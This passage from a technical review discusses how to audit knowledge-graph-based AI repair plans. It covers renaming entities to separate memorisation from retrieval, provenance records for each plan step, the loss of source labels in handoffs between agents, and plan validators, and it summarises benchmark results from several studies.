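Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, renamed a knowledge graph directly. They took about 161,000 facts from Wikidata and gave each named thing a new name of the same kind. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. A language model turned the facts into documents, which exist in two versions that differ only in their names. The researchers define the "knowledge advantage" as:

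KA = P_R − P_S

P_R is a model's score with the real names, and P_S is its score with the synthetic ones. In closed-book runs on questions that combine several facts, six models scored about 20 out of 100 with real names and almost zero with synthetic ones, so KA was about 20.

Retrieving documents once before answering raised both scores but didn't close the gap, which grew by 4 points for GPT-5-mini. When the researchers instead gave the models the right documents, mixed with irrelevant ones, the gap disappeared or reversed. Most of the difference therefore came from retrieval. The search system relied on a language model and found fewer of the right documents when the names were unfamiliar. An auditor who renames a whole database and runs the system again could wrongly blame the model that wrote the plan for triples that the search missed.

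In a second task, the models followed links from page to page towards a target. The researchers counted the steps at which a model's reasoning mentioned something that had not appeared on any page it had visited. When the models could see only the links, GPT-5-mini did this in 48% of its steps and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 60%. When they could also read the pages, the figures fell to 35% and 15%. In one case, a model reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium, so its page probably links to pages about Brussels, although the model had not yet read anything about Belgium.

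*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SeedRG, a method that makes new test questions from existing ones. A language model extracts a graph from a question and its documents, then replaces each entity with an unfamiliar one of the same type. For example, a question about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer becomes one about the singer of "Mellow Vibes Harmony", and the answer changes from Italian-Scottish to Galician-Welsh. The software checks that the new graph has the same structure as the old one. It then gives the new question to a language model three times without the documents, and discards the question if any response contains the answer.

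The table shows leakage, the share of questions that a model answered correctly without documents, before and after this process.

| Question set | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.0% → 1.4% | 45.9% → 13.5% | 31.1% → 4.1% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 62.9% → 11.4% | 38.6% → 12.9% | 40.0% → 5.7% |
| QASC | 75.0% → 14.0% | 82.0% → 17.0% | 77.0% → 16.0% |

Leakage fell by between 67% and 97%. Some of the remaining leakage is probably guessing, especially on QASC, which is multiple choice. Telling a model to write new questions that need the documents worked much less well, with leakage of 18% to 53%. One of these questions was about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*.

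The models also did worse on the new questions even when they had the right documents. GPT-5's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 83.8% to 43.2%. Since the graphs have the same structure, memory may have been helping on the original questions even with the documents in the prompt. But replacing the names may also have made some passages awkward or confusing, and each set has only 70 to 100 questions.

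### Searching or checking a guess

Search agents are models that look things up on the web over many steps. An agent may find an answer that way or already have a guess and search to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this with BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require long searches. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5, an open model, answered 44.5% of them correctly at least once in four attempts.

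The researchers then let agents search a fixed collection from which they had removed every document that supported the answer. Six models had averaged 26.1% without searching but averaged 6.2% when they searched this collection. *LiveBrowseComp* treats the drop as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already suspect. The drop is ambiguous evidence because the collection still contained misleading documents, and an agent that finds no support for its guess has some reason to abandon it, even if the guess was right.

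The search histories are more informative. For each query, the researchers checked where its key information first appeared. With every model, more than half of the queries drew on something from the model's own reasoning rather than from an earlier search result. When a search did return supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. An auditor could trace a plan the same way if the system looks up triples one at a time. If the model mentions 40 newton metres in its reasoning before retrieving the torque triple, the number didn't come from that triple.

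To take memory out of the comparison, the researchers wrote 335 new questions. Each depends on at least one little-known fact from the previous 90 days, such as a software flaw, a sports result or an earthquake. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which was 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 43.2%, compared with 72.1% on BrowseComp. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11, but its score fell the least, so it ranked above several of the others on the new questions.

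People using web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. Since the new questions are no harder for people, the most likely reason models score lower on them is that they can't answer from memory. However, agents and people search differently, so questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for agents.

### Renaming the pump graph

Using a brand-new pump would keep its torque out of the model's memory, but not its draining step, because draining is routine for old and new pumps alike. To put that step out of reach, the auditor has to disguise the ordinary words as well:

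1. Save the retrieved subgraph first, so that both versions contain the same facts.
2. Give every part, action and unit a made-up name, and use it consistently in the triples, the descriptions and the request.
3. Keep plain relation words such as "precedes". A PDDL file defines what each action does, but a triple doesn't, so a made-up word for "precedes" would erase the order of the steps.
4. Send the renamed request without the graph. The graph's steps should not appear.
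5. Request several plans from each version, translate the renamed ones back and compare them.
6. In a separate conversation, ask the model what the disguised graph describes.

| Original | Renamed |
|---|---|
| Write a plan for replacing the seal on this pump | Write a plan for replacing the quib on this zant |
| (drain casing, precedes, unbolt cover) | (morl varn, precedes, tesk olup) |
| (cover bolts, tighten to, 40 newton metres) | (olup dreks, set to, 40 sarns) |

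In the last row, "tighten to" becomes "set to" because the word "tighten" would hint at bolts. Suppose the auditor requests ten plans from each version and gets these invented results:

| Step | Named plans with the step | Renamed plans with the step |
|---|---|---|
| Drain the casing | 10 | 10 |
| Tighten the bolts to 40 newton metres | 10 | 10 |
| Bleed air from the casing | 9 | 0 |
| Run the self-test mode | 4 | 0 |

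The first row shows that the model can take the draining step from the graph when it has no other source. It doesn't prove that the model did so in the named plans, where it could also have written the step from memory. Matching results are weaker evidence if the model guessed in step 6 that the graph describes a repair, which is possible because taking something off, swapping a part and putting the cover back is a recognisable pattern whatever the parts are called.

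The two added steps disappeared when the familiar words did, so those words must have prompted them. This result is equally consistent with the model having remembered the steps or fabricated them.

If only six of the renamed plans had included draining, the auditor would know that the original names had helped the model include that step. The model could have remembered repair guides that used those names, or it could have inferred the step from the ordinary meaning of the words, which is not a fault in a plan.

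### The meaning that renaming removes

A model may write a worse plan from the renamed graph only because the graph has become harder to read. A technician who reads "drain casing" knows that water will come out, and can see that "unbolt" has something to do with bolts, but nothing connects "tesk" with "dreks". Even a person who had never memorised a repair guide would write a worse plan from the renamed graph.

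Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured the effect of renaming the actions and predicates in 40 Blocksworld tasks. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model, wrote valid plans for 67.5% of the tasks with the original names, 47.5% with half of the names replaced, and 40.0% with all of them replaced. Renaming did not change the length of the shortest solutions, and the model never refused. As more names were replaced, it wrote more actions that were malformed or impossible at that point in the plan.

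Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to vocabulary that is harder to interpret. Their design rules out harder problems as a cause, but not memory. Blocksworld is decades old, and words such as "stack" and "unstack" may also have helped the model recall solutions it had seen in training. With 40 tasks, the size of the drop is uncertain too.

Renaming less preserves more meaning. Gu and colleagues changed only proper names and left general knowledge intact, such as the fact that hospitals have doctors. For the pump, that would mean changing the manufacturer, the model number and the part numbers but keeping "drain" and "casing". The graph would be as easy to read as before, but the model could again write the draining step from memory. No choice of names avoids this trade-off, because the model learned from much the same text both what draining is for and that repair guides recommend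 it.

An auditor can still replace names in stages, starting with the model number and moving on to words like "pump" and "casing", and note when a step drops out of the plan. If a step disappears when the model number is replaced, it probably depended on something the language model associated with that product. If it lasts until "pump" and "casing" are replaced, it more likely reflects a general idea about pumps.

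Another option is to keep the words and their meanings but change the rules, so that the standard solution may no longer work. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, added one-sentence constraints to familiar planning tasks, for example that anyone who moves the red block must move the yellow block immediately afterwards. This roughly halved the performance of four reasoning models, though some of the loss must come from the constraints themselves, which can make a task harder or even impossible. The pump's graph could place the drain plug behind the cover, so that the cover has to come off first. A plan that still drains the casing before unbolting the cover follows common practice instead of the graph.

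## Recording the source of each step as the plan is written

An auditor who receives only the finished pump plan has to work out where each step came from by deleting triples, changing values or questioning the model again. Much of this work can be avoided if the system saves the retrieved triples and the exact prompt when it writes the plan. A developer can also design the system so that the way a step is produced establishes where it came from. For example, if a program copies the torque from a triple into the plan, nobody has to test later whether the model remembered the number.

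### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general format for such records. *PROV-DM* (2013) sorts things into entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an entity or an activity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

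In the pump example, the supplied graph and the finished plan are entities, and writing the plan is an activity. The language model and the technician who requested the plan are agents. Named relations link them. The writing "used" the graph, and the plan "was generated by" the writing and "was attributed to" the model.

A further relation, "was derived from", means that one entity affected the content of another. W3C illustrates the difference with an artist who mixes some paint while producing a picture but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. In the same way, a triple can be in the prompt without affecting the plan. The standard doesn't specify how to decide whether a derivation took place, so a developer can use it to record that the draining step came from the graph, but not to find out whether it did.

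### A record for two steps

A system could save the following for two steps of the pump plan. The identifiers and version names are invented.

| Field | Torque step | Air-bleeding step |
|---|---|---|
| Step identifier | step-06 | step-07 |
| Text | Refit the cover and tighten its bolts to 40 newton metres | Bleed air from the casing before starting the pump |
| Triple identifiers | T11 (unbolt cover, reversed by, refit cover), T15 (cover bolts, tighten to, 40 newton metres) | None |
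| Graph version | pump-graph 3.2 | pump-graph 3.2 |
| Model version | planner 2026-10 | planner 2026-10 |
| Label | Graph | Model knowledge |
| Basis of the label | A program selected the triples and inserted the value | The model reported it, and a search found no matching triple |

Four labels cover most cases. "Graph" marks content that the system took from a triple. "Inferred from graph" marks content that follows from the triples, such as the same torque converted to 29.5 pound-feet. "Model knowledge" marks content that came from the model's weights, and "unknown" marks steps whose source the system can't establish.

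If the model wrote the draining step freely with the graph in its prompt, the correct source label is "unknown", even though a triple supports the step. A separate field can record that support. The label "model knowledge" applies to both the remembered air-bleeding step and the fabricated self-test, so it does not distinguish between them.

The identifiers are useful even when a label is uncertain. If the manufacturer changes the torque in version 3.3 of the graph, it can search its records for T15 and find every plan that relied on the old value.

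### What the system can log and what the model reports

The last row of the record matters because some of these fields are much more reliable than others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, review 71 works on tracing AI agents, which are systems in which a model takes actions over several steps. They classify each link in a record by how it arose:

| Type of link | How it arises | Examples for the pump |
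|---|---|---|
| Instrumented | The running software logs it | Which triples were in the prompt, which program inserted "40" |
| Declared | The model reports it | A citation, or a statement that the draining step came from the graph |
| Inferred | A person or program works it out afterwards | The result of a support check or a deletion test |

Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest, because a model can cite a passage it didn't use. They put the model's visible reasoning in the same class, because it is also text the model wrote, not an observation of the computation behind the answer. Instrumented links record events reliably, but they overstate influence. For example, a log may correctly list 30 triples in the prompt when only six affected the plan.

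*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C standard to AI agents. It adds types for agents, the tools they run, model calls, prompts and responses. A small piece of code around the model saves every prompt and response with the model's name and settings. The paper's example simulates metal 3D printing, where GPT-4o chooses how to print each layer and each choice feeds into the next. An engineer who notices a strange decision at layer 2 can trace it back to the sensor data and forward to the layers it affected.

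The researchers demonstrated five such queries but did not measure how accurately the records identify causes. One query retrieves "the reasoning behind the decision" from the model's response. The log shows that the model wrote that reasoning, but the only evidence that the reasoning determined the choice is the model's own statement.

Some later systems make this boundary explicit. *Agent libOS* (2026) logs structural links between events, such as which model call led to which tool call, but does not claim that one event's content caused another's. *LEDGER* (2026) organizes records that other software has captured around an agent's claims, so that a reviewer can trace a result to its evidence.

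Even a factual log is reliable only if whoever keeps it doesn't alter it. Wang and colleagues found that the published descriptions of the tracing systems they compared don't mention protection against later changes. After an accident, a manufacturer could edit the record of the torque value its graph contained, and an outside auditor might not notice.

### Letting a program choose the steps

A developer can have a program choose the steps, so that the source labels don't depend on what the model reports. For the pump, the program would follow the "precedes" triples, give each step an identifier and ask the model only to turn each one into a readable instruction. The label "graph" would then come from the program's log for the action as well as the torque.

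Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SOPRAG*, go part of the way with a system for industrial operating procedures. It works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts a flow graph from each written procedure, with actions, decisions and the connections between them.
2. The software finds the procedure that best fits an operator's question.
3. It converts that procedure's flow graph into an ordered list and places the list in the prompt.
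4. GPT-4o writes the instructions.

Lin and colleagues describe the flow as verified but acknowledge that its accuracy depends on the model that extracted it. Only the prompt restricts GPT-4o to the list, so it can still add a step.

They tested the system with 1,000 questions, all written by a language model, on procedures from four fields, including data centres and airline services. GPT-4o wrote the answers and also judged whether they were step-by-step, precise, concise and clear, giving average scores between 0.98 and 1.00. Faithfulness, which measures how much of an answer the retrieved material supports, was only 0.77 to 0.88, so a well-organised procedure can evidently still contain unsupported content. A competing graph system, HippoRAG 2, was more faithful in three of the four fields, but its instructions scored lower for quality.

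The right procedure came first in the search results for only 40% to 64% of the questions. If the system retrieves the wrong pump's procedure, the plan will be for the wrong machine even if it records the source of every step accurately.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BioMARS 2.0*, use stricter controls to write laboratory protocols from published articles:

1. A model selects a source article, and the system divides it into segments with identifiers.
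2. The model extracts operations and timings, each with a supporting quotation. A program checks that the quotation appears in the article.
3. The model arranges these into an ordered plan. Every step keeps its source sentences and their identifiers.
4. The model writes the text of the individual steps.
5. A program assembles the text by step identifier and adds the numbering and the permitted citations.
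6. A component called Critic compares the text with the plan. It applies fixed rules instead of asking a model, and looks for missing, repeated, unknown or reordered steps and for numbers that don't match.

The model still chooses the steps in this design, but it does so before writing, which gives the later stages a fixed list to check against. For the pump, Critic would flag the self-test if it appeared as a separate step, because the plan has no identifier for it. The self-test would be harder to catch inside an existing step with a valid identifier, such as "Refit the cover and run the self-test". Qiu and colleagues' system also checks for changes of meaning against the source, but their evaluations did not measure how many it catches. The quotation check has a similar gap, since a genuine sentence from the article may not support the step attached to it.

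The researchers compared BioMARS with FlashRAG, a toolkit for ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, on 47 tasks with four models. Experts reviewed the scores, which measured how well each protocol matched its source article, among other qualities. Average scores were 74 to 82 out of 100 with FlashRAG and 87 to 95 with BioMARS. In one task, BioMARS kept the instruction to grow cells in 5% oxygen for ten days, then 20%, while FlashRAG's protocol gave no oxygen level.

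A second test converted 119 steps into commands for a laboratory robot. The commands scored about 84 to 86 out of 100 for agreement with the source. One model's command contained the wrong growth medium, although the source gave the right one. Neither test scored the source links or ran the system without Critic, so the gains can't be attributed to the record-keeping.

### Filling placeholders from the graph

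Another design lets the model draft the structure but has a program supply the identifiers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval* (Sharma, Pal and Zouaq, 2025) applies this design to SPARQL, a language for querying knowledge graphs. SPARQL queries refer to things by codes, such as Q937 for Albert Einstein in Wikidata, and models often invent these codes.

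In the PGMR method, the model writes a placeholder such as "entity1" wherever a code belongs, and gives each placeholder a name and a short description, such as "Albert Einstein, German-born theoretical physicist". A retriever looks for that name in a stored list of real codes. If it finds no match or several, it picks the entry whose name and description are closest in meaning to the model's.

Sharma and colleagues tested three models on three sets of questions and measured the share of queries that contained at least one nonexistent code. The share averaged 75.4% when the models wrote the codes themselves, 8.7% when the prompt included likely codes, and almost zero with PGMR.

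That figure is close to guaranteed because the retriever can only return codes from the list, though it can still return the wrong one. On QALD-10, a set of difficult questions, GPT-4o with PGMR invented no codes but chose exactly the right set of entities for only 65.5% of the queries. With codes in the prompt instead, GPT-4o invented some in 11.4% of queries but chose the right set for 74.6%. PGMR still gave slightly better final answers on QALD-10.

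The retriever can also refuse when its best match isn't close enough. The researchers removed some entities from the list and tried different thresholds with Llama 3.1 8B. With a higher threshold, the system was better at refusing queries it could no longer answer, but produced fewer correct queries for the rest.

For the pump, the model would draft "tighten [cover bolts] to [specified torque]" without seeing the graph, and a program would fill in 40 newton metres. The model might also draft "run [self-test mode]". Without a threshold, the retriever could replace that placeholder with the nearest real part, such as the power switch, and the plan would then contain a genuine identifier in a step that makes no sense.

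A single label is too coarse for a step whose action came from the model and whose number came from the graph. But the design does show where the draining step came from. If the model drafts that step before it receives any triples, the action came from its own knowledge, and the matching triple only confirms it.

### Keeping a graph of the evidence

A plan often changes after the first draft, and a record of its sources has to change with it. *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which AI agents carry out machine-learning research and maintain a graph of their evidence as they go. Each node is a problem, gap, hypothesis, experiment, finding or claim. The permitted links are also typed, so an experiment "produces" a finding and a finding "supports" a claim.

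The system works in a loop:

1. Agents build a first graph from the literature and some initial experiments.
2. An inspector, which is a language model, looks for weak nodes, such as a claim that goes beyond its finding.
3. Other agents rewrite the earliest weak node and everything that depends on it.
4. If the repair leaves more weak nodes than before or breaks a valid chain, the system restores an earlier version.
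5. A writing agent starts only when every claim kept in the graph has a complete chain of evidence.

In one run, the literature gap was about overcomplicated classifiers, but the hypothesis was about attention patterns inside a model. The experiment had run without errors, so a log of completed tasks would not have revealed the problem. The inspector flagged the mismatch, and the agents replaced the hypothesis, experiment, finding and claim in turn.

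Ren and colleagues compared EviGraph with two other research systems on 45 tasks, running all three on the same underlying model. They had a language model extract the claims from each finished paper and judge whether the run's records supported them.

| System | Claims with support in the records | Reported values that match the records |
|---|---|---|
| EviGraph | 37.9% | 87.7% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 27.0% | 53.0% |
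| NanoResearch | 14.4% | 96.2% |

EviGraph had the best claim support, but more than 60% of its claims failed the check, even though writing could begin only after the graph passed inspection. The researchers think the measured support rate is too low because the extraction picks up broad claims that are hard to trace. The writing agent may also have added claims that were not in the graph, since it expands the approved nodes into a full paper. The comparison doesn't isolate the evidence graph's effect, because the researchers did not test the system with individual components removed.

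The dependency links would suit a repair plan. If the value in T15 changes from 40 to 45 newton metres, a system could follow its links to the torque step and to any later step where the technician checks for 40. A program can find those steps reliably if the links are right. A model would still have to decide whether a step depends on a triple, as with EviGraph's inspector.

### Losing the source between agents

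A plan may pass through several agents, with one reading the graph, another planning the repair and a third writing the instructions. Each usually passes a summary to the next. Suppose the planner notes that bleeding the air is general practice and isn't in the graph, then passes on "refit the cover, bleed the air and restart the pump". The writing agent can't tell that one of those steps has a different source.

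*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) measured a similar loss using 100 scenarios in which five web pages make the same claim about something fictional, and all five trace back to one weak source. In one scenario, all five pages give 1204 as the founding date of a town called Veramoor, but the date comes from an anonymous forum post whose author was guessing. The model should report the date with a caution. In 96 matching control scenarios, at least two independent primary records support the claim, so the model should accept it.

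In the handoff test, a model read the pages and summarised them, then answered from its summary without seeing the pages. In some runs the summary came with a label, a separate field that classified the source. The label came either from the model itself or from Claude Opus, which had classified all 100 weak sources correctly. The table shows how many of the 100 weak claims each model recognised as weak when asked, and how many it presented as established fact in each condition.

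| Model | Recognised as weak | Established, from the pages | Established, from its summary | Established, summary and own label | Established, summary and Opus's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 74 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 72 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 62 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o recognised nearly all the weak sources but presented 76 of the claims as fact when it had only its own summary. Adding its own label reduced this to 3. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the judgement is lost in the handoff. But GPT-4o made almost as many errors (72) when it had the pages themselves, which complicates that conclusion. Summarising made a clear difference only for GPT-4.1. These models seem not to act on what they can recognise about a source unless it is stated explicitly.

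In a smaller test with the pages present, GPT-4o-mini still presented 22 of 30 weak claims as fact when it was also given a map of which page cited which. When it was given a label stating the conclusion about the source, it presented none of them as fact. This suggests that passing on the full list of triples with a plan is no substitute for marking the source of each step.

The label can be a fixed English sentence, which worked as well as a data field. With Opus's label, the four models accepted all 384 control claims. Freely written summaries that had to explain the source also prevented every error on the weak claims, but the models accepted only 344 of the controls because the summaries introduced additional doubts. A program should therefore copy the label from one agent to the next without letting a model reword it.

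Copying labels also preserves mistakes. When the researchers used a less capable model to write the labels, it marked 41 weak sources as independent. The four models then presented the claim as fact in 159 of the resulting 164 cases. If an early agent labels the self-test "graph", later agents will probably repeat the error. Each handoff in the study also carried only one claim, but a plan needs a label for every step. An agent may merge two steps with different labels.

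### Making room for useful additions

Taking every step from the graph has the same drawback as a strict instruction, since the pump plan omits the air-bleeding step, and there is no record of the omission. BioMARS leaves a value blank when the source doesn't give it, as with the volume of liquid in one medium change. That is safer than a guess, but someone has to supply the volume before the robot can do the work.

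Even BioMARS can't work from the source's words alone. The instruction "Medium is changed every other day" doesn't include taking the dish out of use, removing the old liquid or putting the dish back in the incubator. The system adds steps like these because the robot needs them. A rule that accepted only steps stated in the source would reject them.

A developer could instead have a program build the main plan from the graph and let the model suggest extra steps in a separate list labelled "model knowledge". An engineer reviewing the list would accept the air-bleeding step and reject the self-test. The technician should still be able to see suggestions that nobody has reviewed.

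If the engineer adds the accepted step to the graph, future plans will label it "graph". The new triple therefore needs its own record showing that the model suggested the step and the engineer approved it. Without this record, a later auditor would think the manufacturer had specified the step. The record could also include a supporting passage, like those TGComplete retrieves for missing edges.

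## Checking whether the steps exist, fit together and work

Knowing where every step came from doesn't show that a plan will work. A model could take all six pump steps from the graph and still tell the technician to unbolt the cover before draining the casing. An auditor has to check the whole plan to catch that mistake. The simplest checks need only a list of the parts and actions that exist. Others need rules for what each action requires, a machine to try the plan on, or a correct procedure to compare it with.

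### Looking up each step in a catalogue

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to automate office work. *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues, 2025) describes ServiceNow's system for turning a written request into a workflow, a series of steps that the software then carries out. One request is to find all open cases of any user who becomes inactive and reassign them to that user's manager. Every step has to exist in the customer's installation. Installations differ and customers add their own steps, so the system searches the customer's catalogue for likely steps and suggests them to the model.

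An earlier study of the same task, *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Béchard and Marquez Ayala, 2024), measured "hallucinated steps", the share of a workflow's steps that don't exist in the catalogue. It also measured how much the steps overlapped with those of the expected workflow, ignoring order. The researchers trained four sizes of StarCoderBase, an open model for code, on the company's workflows and tested them on 157 requests from expert users.

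| Model size | Invented steps, no suggestions | Invented steps, with suggestions | Overlap, no suggestions | Overlap, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15.7% | 7.2% | 0.645 | 0.619 |
| 3 billion | 14.0% | 1.7% | 0.648 | 0.641 |
| 7 billion | 13.7% | 1.9% | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| 15.5 billion | 16.0% | 4.0% | 0.662 | 0.667 |

The suggestions removed most of the invented steps but barely changed the overlap, so the models evidently wrote more real steps without choosing many more of the right ones. Béchard and Marquez Ayala make a similar point about formal grammars, which can restrict a model to real steps but can't help it choose the ones a request needs. The models tested are now several generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

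A knowledge graph can serve as the catalogue. *RecipeMasterLLM* (2025) describes a system that writes instructions for a household robot and checks them by querying the robot's knowledge graph. If the instructions name an object or a term that the graph lacks, the query usually fails and the system prompts the model again. In 100 attempts at each of four commands, the number of usable results ranged from 73 for cleaning a dining table to 97 for looking at the objects on it.

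A catalogue can distinguish between the two added steps in the pump plan if it covers more than the supplied graph. For example, if the manufacturer's full parts list includes a vent plug but no self-test mode, the air-bleeding step passes and the self-test fails. If a real part is missing from the list, the check can't distinguish it from an invented one. Even if the vent plug is listed, this repair may not need it.

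### Counting matches with the graph

Two standard measures compare the plan's steps with those in the graph:

step precision = plan steps that match the graph / all plan steps

step recall = graph steps that appear in the plan / all graph steps

Six of the pump plan's eight steps match steps in the graph, so its precision is 6/8, or 75%. The plan includes all six of the graph's steps, so its recall is 6/6, or 100%.

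The two added steps, the self-test and the air-bleeding step, lower precision by the same amount. Deleting either one raises precision to 6/7, about 86%, even though deleting the self-test improves the plan and deleting the air-bleeding step makes it worse. A plan without either step scores 100% on both measures but leaves air in the casing.

The scores also depend on how the steps are divided and matched. If the model splits "cut the power and close the valves" into two steps, seven of nine steps match and precision rises to 78%, although the instructions are the same. A matching rule that compares only the actions would accept a torque of 60 newton metres. Neither measure accounts for the order of the steps.

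Marquez Ayala and colleagues score a workflow by representing it as a tree and counting the changes needed to turn it into the expected one. On 30 workflows, this score had a correlation of 0.78 with experts' ratings. But it compares each workflow with a single expected one, so a different workflow that works just as well loses points.

The score also doesn't account for broken rules, such as an "else" branch with no "if" before it. The researchers counted those errors separately and found at least one in 17.3% of GPT-4o's 108 workflows. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost equal similarity scores, but GPT-4o fell well behind when the researchers gave every workflow with such an error a score of zero.

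### Simulating the plan with formal rules

A plan validator is a program that works through a plan one action at a time and checks whether each is possible. It needs a list of preconditions, which must be true before an action, and effects, which the action makes true or false. The rules for the pump might look like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power and close the valves | None | Power off, valves closed |
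| Drain the casing | Power off, valves closed | Casing empty |
| Unbolt the cover | Casing empty | Cover off |
| Pull off the old seal | Cover off | Old seal out |
| Press on the new seal | Cover off, old seal out | New seal in |
| Refit the cover | New seal in | Cover on, bolts tight |

Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, sets out the standard calculation. Leaving out numerical conditions, the validator treats the state of the world, s, as the set of facts that are currently true. An action is possible if all its preconditions are in s, and it produces a new state:

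s′ = (s without the facts the action makes false) ∪ (the facts it makes true)

The validator treats any fact missing from the starting state as false. For example, if nobody has recorded that the pump's power is off, the validator treats it as on.

According to *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026), VAL, the validator used in the renamed planning tasks, checks that each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and that the final state meets the goal. If the plan fails, VAL reports the first action whose preconditions don't hold. If a pump plan unbolts the cover before draining the casing, VAL would report the unbolting step, because "casing empty" is not yet true. It would give the same message if the plan left out draining altogether.

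The goal determines which omissions the validator can find. If the goal is a new seal and a closed cover, a plan that leaves out bleeding the air passes. To catch that omission, an engineer would have to make "pump running" the goal and add a rule that the pump can't start with air in the casing. A wrong torque also passes unless a rule sets the value.

### How often generated plans pass

Kang used formal rules to test language models on 2,296 small workflow problems. Each problem offers two to five actions, and an action can run only when the system has its inputs. For example, a visa application might need a passport number, which the system must first ask the user for. The problems used labels such as "a__1" instead of real names, so the models could not rely on what they remembered about visas.

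A plan is sound if every action can run, valid if it is sound and reaches the goal, and optimal if it is valid and no shorter valid plan exists. VAL could not handle some features of these problems, so Kang used a planning program instead. The program received the goal and the model's actions, and if it had to add actions to reach the goal, the model's plan was invalid.

On solvable problems, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote sound plans 91% of the time, valid plans about 85% of the time and optimal plans 69% of the time. The last two figures differ because some plans worked but were longer than necessary. A validator accepts an unnecessary step if the action exists and its preconditions hold. A longer plan can be better, however, such as a pump plan that includes air bleeding.

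All the models in *Scaling LLM Planning* had trouble recognising problems with no solution. That study dates from 2025 and covers only open models, but *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, from October 2026, reports the same weakness. Its four models rarely recognised impossible tasks, despite a warning that some might be impossible. A repair model with this weakness might write a complete plan from a graph that lacks an essential step.

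The most common failure in that study was an action whose preconditions didn't hold. More elaborate prompting and agent designs cost up to 20 to 30 times as much without improving average success. The study therefore advises developers to have a validator block impossible actions.

### Where the rules come from

Someone has to write the preconditions and effects. *SAGE* (2026) describes a planner for household tasks whose validator consists of about 250 lines of rules that people wrote from a simulator's list of actions. The validator never calls a language model, and it returns each violation to the planner as feedback. *SPIN* (2026) uses a simpler program, which checks a plan's format, the dependencies between its tasks and the names of the agents assigned to them. This program needs no model to check a plan, and neither do the fixed checks against a stored plan in BioMARS.

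Writing such rules for every machine takes a lot of work. Karpodinis and Kalles (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-Generated Procedural Knowledge for Virtual Laboratory Planning*, tried to get them from a language model instead. Their method prepares exercises for a simulated science laboratory:

1. A person lists the equipment, its possible states and the available actions.
2. For each piece of equipment, a language model writes 250 examples. Each gives a state, an action, the resulting state and a verdict on whether the action was plausible.
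3. The software groups identical cases and averages the verdicts, then sets aside cases with mixed evidence.
4. It looks for conditions that nearly always hold when an action succeeds.
5. If one action produces a condition that another requires, the software places it earlier.

In step 4, the software calculates the support for a condition v, such as "bottle open":

support(v) = successful cases with v / all successful cases

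The condition becomes a requirement if its support reaches a threshold γ and no alternative has support above 1 − γ. For an electronic pipette, the method correctly found that the bottle must be open, the pipette empty and the power on before drawing water.

The model's verdicts were sometimes wrong, as when it judged that a pipette full of water could not empty into a flask that already contained water. That mistake did not reach the final rules, but averaging can't remove an error that the model makes consistently. The researchers counted 41 of the 75 rules for six pieces of equipment as weak, meaning that the examples didn't exclude the alternatives. These included 26 of the 31 rules for a magnetic stirrer.

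They also used the rules to repair one 30-step procedure after deliberately putting steps in the wrong order in six places. The longest run of steps in the correct relative order, allowing for gaps, grew from 24 to 28. This is an early feasibility test, since they matched the rules to the steps by hand and reported the best of several settings.

The validator is a less independent check when a model wrote its rules. A person supplied the list of actions, so the model could not have invented a self-test mode for a pump. But it could have made up a requirement for a real action, such as warming the casing before unbolting the cover. The validator would then reject a correct plan that leaves out the warming and accept one that includes it. An auditor therefore needs to know where both the rules and the steps came from.

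### Running the plan

The most direct test is to carry out the plan. *Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with workflows for Dify, a commercial platform for building AI applications. The benchmark has 79 instructions, each with three test cases, grouped into tasks in which the user changes the requirements from one round to the next.

The pass rate covers checks made without running the workflow. The platform must be able to import it, its inputs and outputs must match the request, and GPT-5.1 must judge that it is consistent and contains the essential components. For the resolve rate, the platform runs the workflow on the test cases, and GPT-5.1 judges whether the resulting text meets the request.

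| Model | Pass rate | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.2% | 60.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.3% | 48.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69.2% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.5% | 47.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | 62.5% | 35.0% |

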